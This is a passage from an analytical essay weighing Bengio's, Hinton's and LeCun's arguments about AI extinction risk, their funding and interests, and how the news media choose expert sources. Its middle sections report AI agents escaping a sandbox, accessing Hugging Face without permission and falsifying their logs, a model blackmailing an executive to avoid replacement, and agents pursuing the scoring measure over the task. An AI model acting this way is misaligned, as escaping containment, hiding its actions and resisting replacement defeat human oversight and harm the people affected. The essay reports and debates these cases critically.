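Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* lists among LawZero's backers the Future of Life Institute, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, the research organisation of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. The Future of Life Institute also organised two of the statements Bengio signed. Tallinn co-founded the institute and was an early investor in Anthropic.

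LawZero's main project, Scientist AI, is a system meant to have no goals of its own. It would estimate how likely an answer is to be true instead of asserting it, and would monitor AI agents, which act on their users' behalf, for signs of deception or harm. Bengio said at the launch that he wanted to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI laboratories to pay for a version as large as the leading commercial systems.

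Canada and Germany agreed to fund LawZero in September 2026. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's share at CAN$150 million and Germany's at €100 million. LawZero (2026) describes the total as "up to" CAN$300 million, so the institute may not receive all of it. Part of the money will pay for computing equipment in Canada and an office in Berlin. The ministers had other reasons besides safety. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity", and the two countries had already launched a technology alliance in February (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026).

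Bengio's personal standing is useful to LawZero in raising money. In January, when LawZero announced a board that includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation, it described Bengio as the most-cited living scientist in any field and named fundraising as one of the board's priorities for the year. Bengio was also still warning the public in his own name. In May, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that he thought extinction could come within ten years.

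### LeCun's dissent at Meta

LeCun was as blunt as his opponents from the start. In June 2023, two weeks after the one-sentence statement, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) contrasted a survey of CEOs' fears with LeCun's view that such a threat was "preposterously ridiculous".

That autumn the disagreement became a public argument among friends. In October, Ng told the Australian Financial Review that big technology companies were "lying" about some of AI's risks to bring about strict regulation and shut out competitors. Hinton replied on X that his own case did not fit this theory, because he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. He has since called that account of his departure a myth, which weakens his example, though he no longer worked for Google when he replied.

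LeCun joined in by praising his employer, Meta, VentureBeat reported. "At least *one* Big Tech company," he wrote, was releasing its models openly "and not lying about AI existential risk". He added that he had not accused anybody of lying, though his remark about Meta seemed to imply it. He thought some technology leaders were genuinely worried but wrong, and that a superiority complex led them to believe that they could be trusted with powerful AI and the public could not. Bengio had just written in the Globe and Mail that AI's major risks were keeping him awake at night. LeCun criticized him more mildly than the technology leaders, telling Hinton that he and Bengio were unintentionally helping companies that wanted to protect their business by having open research banned.

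Hinton complained in turn that LeCun, by calling the risk tiny, was giving great weight to his own opinion and hardly any to those of many equally qualified experts. The complaint is reasonable, but it also applies to Hinton. If equally qualified people disagree, each has some reason to move towards the other, so LeCun should raise his estimate and Hinton should lower his. LeCun's point about unintentional help has a different weakness, because a warning can be useful to lobbyists and still be true. The friendships survived, and LeCun posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio as a reminder that people can disagree about important things "but still be good friends".

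LeCun has been much harsher about Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The Decoder reported that LeCun, while still at Meta, called Amodei a "doomer" who nevertheless kept working on human-level AI. LeCun said he could think of only two explanations, that Amodei was dishonest or corrupt, or that he had a "huge superiority complex". He left out Anthropic's own explanation, that if somebody is going to build dangerous technology anyway, it is better for cautious people to be among the first. That argument may be wrong, but someone can hold it honestly and without feeling superior to the public.

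LeCun also argued for openness. At a United Nations summit in Geneva in July 2025, the chief executive of The Atlantic asked him whether the West should restrict access to powerful models such as Meta's Llama. He answered that rivals would get the technology anyway after a delay, while the West would lose what it learns from other countries' research. "It's a bit like shooting yourself in the foot," he said, according to Observer's *Meta’s Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension* (2025).

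### From Meta to AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta after 12 years, seven of them as chief AI scientist, to build AMI Labs in Paris. The company is developing "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves, which he expects to replace large language models. It raised about $1 billion in March 2026. *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, a column in the Argentine newspaper *Perfil*, observes that the "godfather" now also competes with the companies he criticises.

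In May 2026, LeCun told Axios "Don't listen to CEOs", saying they "have a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", as Capacity quotes him. He also said that some high-school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

The advice is sensible as far as it goes, since the chief executive of an AI company does gain if investors believe that its products are immensely powerful. But LeCun did not apply the same reasoning to himself, though he has AMI Labs to promote. The reasoning also applies to fewer people than his listeners might suppose. Hinton, for example, runs no company and was warning of extinction while LeCun was still at Meta.

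LeCun had been more consistent on employment a few weeks earlier. Financial Express' *AI Guru Yann LeCun calls Anthropic’s Dario Amodei ‘deluded’* reports that he told people not to listen to Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Bengio, Hinton "or me on this topic", and named five economists to consult instead. One of them, Daron Acemoglu, contributed to Bengio's report. LeCun has not offered a similar list for extinction, where the relevant profession is much less clear.

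At a trade fair in Paris in June, LeCun criticised the American government for blocking foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models. He called the restriction medieval and compared it to banning the printing press (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). He was defending access to a competitor's products, which fits a principle better than a narrow commercial motive, though a Paris company might well want to use those products too.

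In the Fortune interview of 1 October 2026, LeCun said much more about his opponents' character than about their arguments. Forlini quotes him as saying that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and now focuses on AI risk. He called it "super toxic", said its followers in the laboratories suffered from "paranoia", and described Amodei as "completely deluded". As evidence, he pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two charitable funders aligned with the movement. Amodei denies being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says its employees hold a range of views.

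These remarks do little to show that the warnings are false. A man's family ties may explain how he came to worry about extinction, but they have no bearing on whether he is right. LeCun made a better point about the July attack on Hugging Face when he said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." Chan and colleagues, drawing on investigations by OpenAI and two outside research groups, give a rather different account. OpenAI had set its agents to complete a cybersecurity evaluation in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Everybody agrees that the containment was poor. People who have read the logs should judge whether the agents merely followed instructions, and LeCun's Turing Award is not evidence either way.

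### Who gains from fear, and who gains from calm

LeCun's main accusation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules for their industry to keep competitors out. If a law required a $20 million safety audit for every new model, a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on each audit, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million could not afford one. Rules on open-weight models could have a similar effect without any fee. If developers had to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, they could not lawfully publish a model's weights, because published weights cannot be recalled.

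In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used AI to carry out a serious cyberattack with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open-source rivals, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI, had made much the same charge. LeCun went further in a post on 22 November 2026, claiming that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" since 2019 so that open models would become illegal "and *he* would stay in control".

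Amodei denies this. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he said in July 2026, and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. In October 2025 he had also answered Sacks by pointing out that the California safety law Anthropic supported exempts companies with revenue below $500 million a year. The exemption is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups but a poorer one to the complaint about open models, since Meta is far above the threshold. Amodei still argues that the most powerful models could help people carry out cyberattacks and biological attacks, and he told the Senate in 2023 that a developer loses all control over a model after releasing it. Someone who accepts that argument might well restrict the strongest open models without banning the rest, so LeCun is exaggerating a real disagreement.

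Many of those who make the charge have interests too. In 2025 Nvidia accused Anthropic of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic supports export controls on the advanced chips that Nvidia sells, and the dispute was partly about those controls. Wilcox (2026) repeated the accusation in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* in November 2026, after Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Frightening talk has not driven investors away, but the valuation does not show that such talk attracted them.

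LeCun also gives two explanations of Amodei's warnings that are hard to reconcile. One is that Amodei is deluded, which implies that he believes the warnings, and the other is that they are a trick to win control of the industry. According to Perfil, LeCun even called Amodei honest in the same interview. He also told Forlini that saying AI could kill everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which seems to contradict the "fear marketing" theory. Perfil's columnist suggests that both explanations could hold, because a man can be sincere about a danger and still profit from it.

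Neither charge fits Bengio very well, because he has no AI product to sell and LeCun treats him as an unwitting helper. It is fair to ask, though, whether LawZero has given him a reason to keep warning about AI risk. LawZero says it is a non-profit so as to be "insulated from market and government pressures", according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. A non-profit has no shareholders to enrich, which removes one temptation. But LawZero now depends on the Canadian and German governments for most of its growth, and they would have little reason to keep funding it if Bengio said the danger had passed.

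LeCun's interest was clearer while he was at Meta, which released its Llama models openly and whose strategy strict rules on open models would have directly damaged. He has answered that his belief in openness came first, and that he made open research a condition of joining the company in 2013. Such rules would hurt his new company less than they would have hurt Meta, but it would benefit more than Meta if people stopped believing in the power of large language models.

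The timing of Bengio's and LeCun's statements helps a little in judging how far self-interest has shaped them. Bengio signed the pause letter two years before LawZero existed, so its funding cannot have caused his alarm. LeCun told a Geneva audience in July 2025 that large language models were a "dead end" on the way to human-level AI, while his employer, Meta, was spending heavily on them. Both statements are stronger evidence of sincerity than they would be today, when the warning helps Bengio raise money for a remedy and the criticism helps LeCun sell an alternative. LeCun's dismissal of extinction risk is harder to test in this way, because it suited Meta and now suits AMI Labs, which is consistent with either self-interest or sincere belief.

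## The arguments the three scientists give

All three scientists give reasons for their views, and a reader can weigh those reasons without knowing who gave them. Bengio wrote his out as a sequence of definitions, hypotheses and claims. Hinton and LeCun have given theirs across lectures and interviews, but each man's case can be summarized as a few premises and a conclusion.

### Hinton: copies that learn together

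Hinton's argument begins with a difference between computers and brains, which he described in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), the abstract of a talk. A digital network can run on any suitable computer, so it survives when one computer breaks. A person's knowledge depends on the particular connections in one brain and dies with it. People can pass some of it on by teaching, but "education is a slow and painful process". From there his premises are:

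1. Identical copies of a digital network can study different material and pool what they learn, which brains cannot do.
2. Digital systems will therefore probably become much more intelligent than people.
3. A system with a goal works out subgoals for itself, and staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal.
4. If a superintelligent system tried to take control, people probably could not stop it.

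He concludes that the most urgent question in AI research is how to make sure that such systems never want to take control.

Engineers routinely train large networks by pooling what many copies learn. Suppose 1,000 copies of a network start with identical weights, and each reads a different set of documents. Each copy calculates how much it would change every weight. If a connection has a weight of 0.50 and the 1,000 proposed changes average 0.02, every copy raises that weight to 0.52. Each copy then benefits from all 1,000 sets of documents after reading only one. A lecturer cannot share what she knows this way, because her students cannot copy the connections in her brain.

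Pooling helps to explain why a chatbot knows so much. It is less clear that pooling leads to much greater intelligence, since someone can know many facts and still reason badly about a new problem. Hinton words this step cautiously, writing that digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biological computation. In his interview with the Nobel Prize website, he gave a different argument, that leading researchers hardly disagree about whether machines will become more intelligent than people, only about when. This is an argument from authority, but a fairly good one, since even LeCun says only that such machines are very far off.

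Most of Hinton's case depends on the subgoals. A superintelligence that never tried to gain power would be dangerous only if dangerous people controlled it. In September 2026 he explained the idea to The Atlantic with the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, as Ma reports. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that it should get rid of people. A "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide to have a better world to live in. Hinton concedes that the example therefore becomes less worrying as the system becomes cleverer.

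He still worries despite this concession, because a system can understand what people meant without acting on it. A tax lawyer may know exactly what lawmakers intended and still use a loophole. Hinton said that today's systems mainly aim to achieve "whatever goal you give them", not human well-being. Survival can also become a subgoal. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off.

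The best reply is that the value of control depends on the job. A robot fetching one cup of coffee gains almost nothing by taking over the kitchen, and someone would probably stop it if it tried. Developers can also give a system small tasks with deadlines and train it to accept being switched off. The argument is strongest for a system with an open-ended goal and little supervision. It does not support Hinton's broader statement that a superintelligent AI would "a lot of the time" take control "because that's the way to get stuff done".

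In tests and accidents in 2025 and 2026, AI systems adopted subgoals that nobody gave them. Hinton cites attempts at blackmail. In the best-known case, in 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave a model access to a fictional company's emails. The emails revealed that an executive was planning to replace the model and was having an affair, and the model threatened to expose the affair. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the test shows that a model can resort to blackmail but not how often one would in ordinary use.

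Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, lists more recent cases. OpenAI's agents broke into a German website in May 2026 and turned it into a message board for one another, and a report by Britain's AI Security Institute described an Anthropic model taking on "multiple fake identities". These systems acquired tools and concealed things, but there is no sign that they sought lasting power over people. So far, there is good evidence that systems invent subgoals, but much less evidence that control will be one of them.

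### Bengio: how someone might build a rogue AI

Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a blog post of May 2023, states objections to his own claims and answers them. His premises are:

1. Brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle be as intelligent as a person.
2. A computer that learned as well as a person would surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool the copies' experience and read the whole internet.
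3. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so someone could build a superintelligence that pursues goals on its own.
4. Such a system could do catastrophic harm unless its goals guarantee human well-being.
5. A person, company or army might build one without that guarantee, deliberately or by mistake.

Bengio concludes that governments should invest heavily in reducing the danger, and he suggests that banning autonomous systems more powerful than GPT-4 would be "a good start". He makes the same point about copies as Hinton, whom he thanks for comments on the draft, so the two arguments are not independent.

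Most of these premises concern only what is possible. Bengio defines a rogue AI as one that "could" cause a catastrophe, so a superintelligence without safe goals is a rogue AI almost by definition. He says he is not claiming that anyone will necessarily build one, so how alarming his case is depends on how likely someone is to do so.

Bengio argues that somebody might build a rogue AI on purpose. He has in mind people driven by hatred, a cult or psychosis, who at present lack the means to kill on a huge scale. Making a nuclear bomb takes great wealth and expertise, and one bomb destroys one city, but anybody could follow a published recipe for a rogue AI if the hardware were cheap enough. Bengio points out that users found ways round ChatGPT's restrictions within months, so training AI systems to refuse may not prevent this.

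Designers might also build a rogue AI by mistake if they give it a goal that captures the letter of what they want but not the spirit. Bengio compares this to how society treats companies. People want companies to supply useful goods without doing harm, but tell them to maximise profit within the law. Some companies therefore pollute and pay the fine, and others lobby to change the law. Similarly, an AI might pursue its reward instead of the task the reward was for. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which animals pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains and neglected to eat.

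Competition could make such mistakes more likely. A company or an army gains from a system that acts without waiting for approval, so engineers copy the most autonomous systems and abandon the others. Bengio compares this to evolution and thinks it could produce systems that prioritize their own survival over anything people asked of them.

In his post, Bengio says little about what would happen after someone built a rogue AI. Governments and companies would have AI too, probably running on far more computing power than a terrorist could afford, and could use it to find and stop a rogue system, much as banks use software to catch fraud. Bengio could answer that attack is sometimes much easier than defence. Someone who releases a virus has to succeed only once, while vaccinating eight billion people takes years. The defenders would also need AI they could trust, and nobody yet knows how to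 guarantee that. These are good answers, but they show only that the defence might fail.

Events have supported part of the post. Bengio wrote in 2023 that language models had "little or no agency" but that developers could easily turn them into systems that pursue goals. Companies have since done so, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. The evidence on deliberate misuse is weaker. The AI-assisted cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025 was serious but was not an attempt at mass murder. Stanford University's annual AI Index counted 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to OKdiario's *Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel de Física y padrino de la IA (78 años)*. That count includes deepfakes and other harms unrelated to losing control of AI, and it would grow with wider use even if the systems became no more dangerous.

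Bengio made a stronger claim on a World Economic Forum podcast than in his post, saying that AI systems "have goals that we did not put in". The tests support the narrower claim that systems sometimes act as if they were pursuing an aim nobody set. It is harder to establish whether such an aim persists from one task to the next, which a long campaign against human control would require.

In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) proposed his goal-free Scientist AI as a guardrail for AI agents. But his own account of competition suggests that if companies profit from autonomy, they may not wait for the guardrail or accept one that slows their agents down.

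### LeCun: a limited technology without a motive

LeCun told a meeting in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that AI taking over the world is science fiction, according to a Korean report, iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*. He argues from four premises:

1. Large language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, however large they become.
2. Progress towards systems that can will be gradual, so no AI will suddenly acquire the power to rule people.
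3. The wish to dominate is a product of evolution, and machines did not evolve.
4. Engineers can build AI systems with guardrails that keep them safe.

He concludes that AI will neither wipe out humanity nor take control of it.

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text. LeCun says that a system trained this way does not understand the physical world well enough, and that a robot will need to predict what happens next and do things nobody trained it to do. In lectures since 2023 he has also argued that errors accumulate, because a language model produces an answer one small piece at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of being wrong, and the model can never recover from an error, an answer of *n* pieces has a probability of (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup> of being right. With a 1% error rate, an answer of 100 pieces would be right about 37% of the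 time, and one of 1,000 pieces almost never.

The formula is correct, but newer systems can often recover from errors. They check their work, run a program to see whether it fails, and try again. Without this ability, OpenAI's agents could hardly have carried out the many steps of the Hugging Face attack.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, agrees with LeCun that language models are limited. He puts them at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. But Sutton has co-founded a company to build systems that keep learning from experience, and LeCun hopes to get further with his world models. If either succeeds, the limits of language models will no longer protect people from the risks of AI.

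In Seoul LeCun also said that today's AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, so language models might help to build the systems that replace them. Hinton says that this has begun and that "AI is designing better AI", according to NDTV Profit. This possibility also makes steady, gradual progress less certain. The evidence against LeCun from other sciences is less clear. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude model had helped to discover a new enzyme system, but The New York Times reported that a Copenhagen group says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

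LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American in 2019 that people seek to dominate one another because evolution favoured those who did. A summary of LeCun's views on the French site Developpez.com, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, includes the same argument. It is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence brings ambition. Hinton largely agrees, writing that because digital minds "did not evolve", they should be less prone to religion and war.

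But neither Hinton's argument nor Bengio's depends on machines having an inborn wish to dominate. A chess program has no such wish, yet it tries to control the centre of the board because that helps it win. Bengio's account of competition gives a second answer, since engineers who keep copying the most powerful systems are selecting them as evolution would. LeCun could respond that engineers and customers also select for obedience, as dog breeders have for thousands of years. Selection could favour either dominance or obedience, depending on what buyers reward.

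LeCun's confidence therefore has to rest largely on the guardrails. He said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards developing AI is safer than building jets. Engineers made jets extremely safe partly by studying crashes, and regulators must approve a new design before it carries passengers. Losing control of a superintelligence might leave nobody able to study the failure. The comparison with jets holds only if progress is gradual, as LeCun expects, so that engineers could learn from small accidents first.

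Evidence from 2026 counts against existing safeguards. OpenAI added more after the Hugging Face attack, but Ma reports that some of the further hacks it disclosed in September happened after that. LeCun can fairly reply that these were safeguards on language models, which he wants to replace. He has proposed systems that predict the results of their actions and carry out only plans that satisfy built-in constraints. Nobody has built one with near human-level intelligence, so nobody knows whether the constraints would hold. His jet comparison also depends on proper safety standards, which are close to what Hinton is asking governments for.

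### Two readings of the Hugging Face intrusion

Hinton and LeCun each treat the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as support for what they already believed. According to OKdiario, AI agents escaped their sealed test environment, used leaked login details to get into Hugging Face, and copied private data into a public dataset. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that about 700 agents took part, and it found falsified actions in 7% of the logs.

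In September Hinton called the attack a "little Chernobyl". By November he was comparing it to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a much less harmful accident, and predicting a Chernobyl this year or next, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*. Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* explains that by a Chernobyl he means something like a cyberattack on power infrastructure or a week's disruption of the financial system. The comparison shows how seriously he takes such events, but he did not derive it from the details of this attack, because he was using it beforehand. About a year after winning the Nobel Prize, he said that humanity might need a "Chernobyl moment" to grasp the danger, according to NDTV's *Musk Will Get Richer, Many Will Lose Jobs*.

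The nuclear comparison supports LeCun's argument at least as well as Hinton's. The Chernobyl reactor had no goals, and it exploded during a safety test because its design was flawed and its operators had switched off protections. LeCun sees much the same kind of failure in OpenAI's "leaky" sandboxes. Forlini notes that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also blamed the company, calling the incident the "responsibility of OpenAI management". An OpenAI safety researcher also named the laboratories' poor grasp of cybersecurity as a main reason why AI may cause "great harm to the world". The researcher agrees with LeCun about the fault but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about the danger.

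The agents were able to get out because the sandbox was insecure, and LeCun says they tried because they were following instructions. Hinton might accept much of that, since he fears systems that pursue the goal they are given by means nobody intended. The falsified records are harder for LeCun to explain, because OpenAI had asked its agents to exploit software, not to mislead their supervisors. METR judged in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation was scored. That looks like a mild case of what Bengio described in 2023, a system pursuing the measure of success instead of the task.

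LeCun's explanation will look sufficient if such escapes stop when the sandboxes improve, and Hinton's will look better if more capable agents keep finding ways out of well-designed ones. The escapes OpenAI disclosed in September count somewhat against LeCun, though he could say the new safeguards were badly designed too. If he said so after every escape, no incident could count against him. Hinton has the same problem if he treats every computer security failure as a small Chernobyl.

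Lawmakers can decide who should pay without settling whether a company's agents developed dangerous subgoals or the company merely built a bad sandbox. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the Republican senator Josh Hawley suggested a rule for AI developers at a Senate hearing on 30 September: "if you break it, you pay for it". The rule would apply in either case.

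### Removing the names

If these arguments appeared in an unsigned document, readers could not give any step extra credit because its author had won a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award. They would have to ask what reason was given for it.

| Step | Reason offered | How it stands without a name |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of a network can pool what they learn | Averaging of weight changes | Argued, and engineers can check it |
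| Machines will become far more intelligent than people | Pooling, and agreement among researchers | Partly argued |
| Systems with goals will seek control | Control helps with most goals | Argued, but it depends on the task |
| Someone will build a rogue AI | Hatred, mistakes and competition | Argued as a possibility, without a probability |
| People could not stop a superintelligence | It would be much cleverer than they are | Mostly intuition |
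| The chance of disaster is 10% to 20% | None | Intuition |
| Language models cannot reach human level | They understand the world poorly and accumulate errors | Argued, and partly testable |
| Progress will be gradual | AI develops step by step in many fields | Mostly intuition |
| Machines will not wish to dominate | They did not evolve | Argued, but it leaves subgoals unanswered |
| Guardrails will keep advanced AI safe | Engineers made jets safe | Mostly intuition |

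The percentage is the hardest to defend. Hinton's range for human extinction is the same one he gave in April 2025 for AI eventually taking control from humans, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. An AI could take control without killing everybody, so losing control should be more probable than extinction. An anonymous writer who gave the same number for both would have to explain why. Hinton's statement in his Nobel *Banquet speech* that "we have no idea whether we can stay in control" is easier to defend.

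Both Hinton and Bengio compare AI to a young tiger that may grow up to be dangerous. People know that tigers kill because they have seen adult tigers do it, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. The comparison therefore assumes the resemblance that the argument was supposed to establish, and a reader who had never heard of either man would notice this sooner.

Some of the wider literature has similar weaknesses. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims" and a tendency to describe machines as if they were people. Some papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or awareness of its own mortality. Their search ended in September 2024 and left out blog posts, so it covers neither Bengio's post nor the incidents of 2026.

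Their criticism suggests replacing "wants to take control" with "chooses actions that give it control". The subgoal argument still works after this change, because a system can choose whatever gets the best result without having feelings. Bengio's definition of a rogue AI also still works, since it depends only on behaviour, but the tiger cub analogy does not. LeCun's point that machines lack the wish to dominate becomes much weaker too, because the better versions of the opposing argument never relied on machines having that wish.

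Bengio's writing holds up best without his name attached, mainly because he set out his steps and the objections to them. Even so, his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* begins its list of reasons for concern with the claim that many experts think superhuman AI could arise within a few years. LeCun's technical case against language models also holds up well without his name, but his claim to have "zero concerns" does not follow from it. A reader who found his comparison with jets in an unknown engineer's work would ask for test results.

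## How news coverage selects a few scientists to speak for the field

Most people encounter the laureates' arguments in the news, as a sentence or two from someone a reporter chose to quote. Researchers who have counted the names in AI coverage find that reporters keep going back to the same few experts, who are not always the scientists most cited by other researchers.

### How a scientist becomes a standing source

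A reporter who quotes an expert has to give readers a reason to listen, often in half a sentence. A prize is a good reason, and since 2024 "Nobel laureate" has been enough for Hinton. Citation rankings are another, though they vary depending on who compiles them. The Logic, a Canadian technology publication, calls Bengio the 148th most-cited academic in the world, while his own institute, LawZero, calls him the most-cited living scientist in any field.

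A nickname like "godfather of AI" fits in a headline and lets readers see that a man matters even if they have never heard his name. It works equally well for scientists on both sides of the dispute. In May 2026 a headline described Bengio as an "AI godfather" warning of extinction, and in October another described LeCun as an AI "godfather" with "zero concerns" about it.

Availability also affects which experts get quoted. For *Entraîner l'actualité*, a study of Canadian news coverage, Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues interviewed 14 journalists in 2021. One freelancer said he might earn $200 for a 1,000-word column that took two days. When an article was due the next day, he would call someone already in his contacts who could talk immediately. He attributed this partly to laziness and partly to efficiency, and added that reporters also call people because they know what those people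 will say.

Journalists value speaking well more than technical detail. Another of the journalists remembered being the only reporter at a lecture in which Bengio enlarged photographs to single pixels to show how a computer tells a dog's hair from a meaningless dot. The students were thrilled, but the journalist thought it far too technical for the public. Reporters went to such scientists because of their research but mostly asked them about other things. In 2020, for example, Bengio told the Montreal Gazette how politicians should persuade people to download a Covid-19 app that his laboratory had developed, although his work on neural networks gave him no special knowledge of that question.

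Once a scientist has given a good interview, other reporters copy it. A British technology journalist interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* said that reporters who find a source with "a plausible manner" tend to "stick to them for maybe too long". A tabloid reporter admitted to rewriting material that someone else had gathered, and called this "bridging the line with stealing". If 20 outlets rewrite one interview with Hinton, his warning appears 21 times without any other scientist having checked it.

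### Counting the names

Dandurand and colleagues collected 7,244 articles published from 2012 to 2021 in La Presse, Le Devoir, the Globe and Mail, the Toronto Star and the magazine Maclean's. They used software to pick out the names of people and organisations, then combined variants such as "Hinton" and "Geoff Hinton".

| Name | Occupation | Mentions | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | AI researcher | 491 | 344 |
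| Geoffrey Hinton | AI researcher | 190 | 117 |
| Stephen Hawking | Physicist | 71 | 63 |
| Jean-François Gagné | AI entrepreneur | 65 | 32 |
| Joëlle Pineau | AI researcher | 48 | 30 |
| Yann LeCun | AI researcher | 24 | 15 |
| Yves Gingras | Historian of science | 8 | 7 |

Only a handful of politicians and technology leaders, such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, appeared in news coverage more often than Bengio. Hawking was the critic of AI who appeared most often. Gingras, who thought the media had been naive about AI, appeared far less often than the Terminator, with 79 mentions.

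The Turing Award alone cannot explain these figures, since LeCun shared it, yet Bengio was named 20 times as often. Bengio worked in Montreal and Hinton in Toronto, which made them local experts as well as famous ones. Bengio was more prominent in the French-language papers and Hinton in the English-language ones.

Bengio's total is also less overwhelming than it looks. He appeared in under 5% of the articles, partly because the search also caught stories about a financial company named iA and about video game characters. The Canadian report cites an earlier finding that he appeared in 93% of La Presse's articles on AI. That finding must have come from a much narrower selection, because he cannot have appeared in more than about 15% of La Presse's articles in this collection. The software also counted every mention of a name, whether or not the reporter had quoted the person.

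In those years Bengio and Hinton mostly promoted AI, although Bengio campaigned against autonomous weapons. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, criticise such scientists for acting as spokespeople for a network of laboratories, companies and public funders with a stake in AI's success. They also criticise coverage of the 2023 pause letter, which Bengio signed, for dwelling on a distant future and neglecting present harms such as racism and the exploitation of workers. More recently, a critic told The Logic that Bengio and Hinton were mainly responsible for a negative story about AI that had held back its adoption in Canada. The two men remained prominent while their message changed from promise to danger. This suggests that reporters valued who they were at least as much as what they said, although a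 pioneer's change of mind is also news in itself.

Researchers at the Reuters Institute compared how often AI academics appeared in the news with how often they were cited. They searched 34 British and 80 American news outlets from 1980 to September 2019 for the names of the 150 AI academics in each country with the most Google Scholar citations. The ten most-mentioned people accounted for 76.9% of the mentions in the British sample and 70% in the American one. More than half of the scholars in each country had no mentions. The ten most-cited scholars received only 7.5% of the mentions in Britain and 3.6% in the United States.

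The researchers found no statistically significant relation between citations and news mentions. The sample included only leading scientists, and among them, greater research influence did not bring noticeably more coverage. The result does not mean that reporters ignore scientific achievement, since everyone in the sample already had a great deal of it.

Ties to a company were the strongest predictor of mentions. The 16% of scholars with such ties received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the citations. Corporate press offices may have won them attention, but companies also hire people who are already famous, and the Reuters Institute could not separate the two explanations. Hinton and Bengio were outside the sample because they held university posts in Canada, but Hinton's career illustrates the difficulty. Google hired him after his success in the ImageNet competition, and the company's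 name then became part of his public identity.

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, analysed New York Times articles about AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. Of those mentioned, 61% worked in that industry and only 3.5% came from civil society organisations. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper described industry employees as "AI experts" but a professor at Berkeley as an "outside expert".

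She does not report how many articles she analysed, so it is hard to judge how much the percentages might differ in another three months. Her sample included business news, such as a story about a lawsuit by Musk's company X, and a reporter covering a company will naturally quote its employees. Her categories also record employers rather than opinions, so LeCun, then at Meta, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic would both count as industry voices, though they disagree about almost everything concerning AI's dangers.

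### Alarm without an accident

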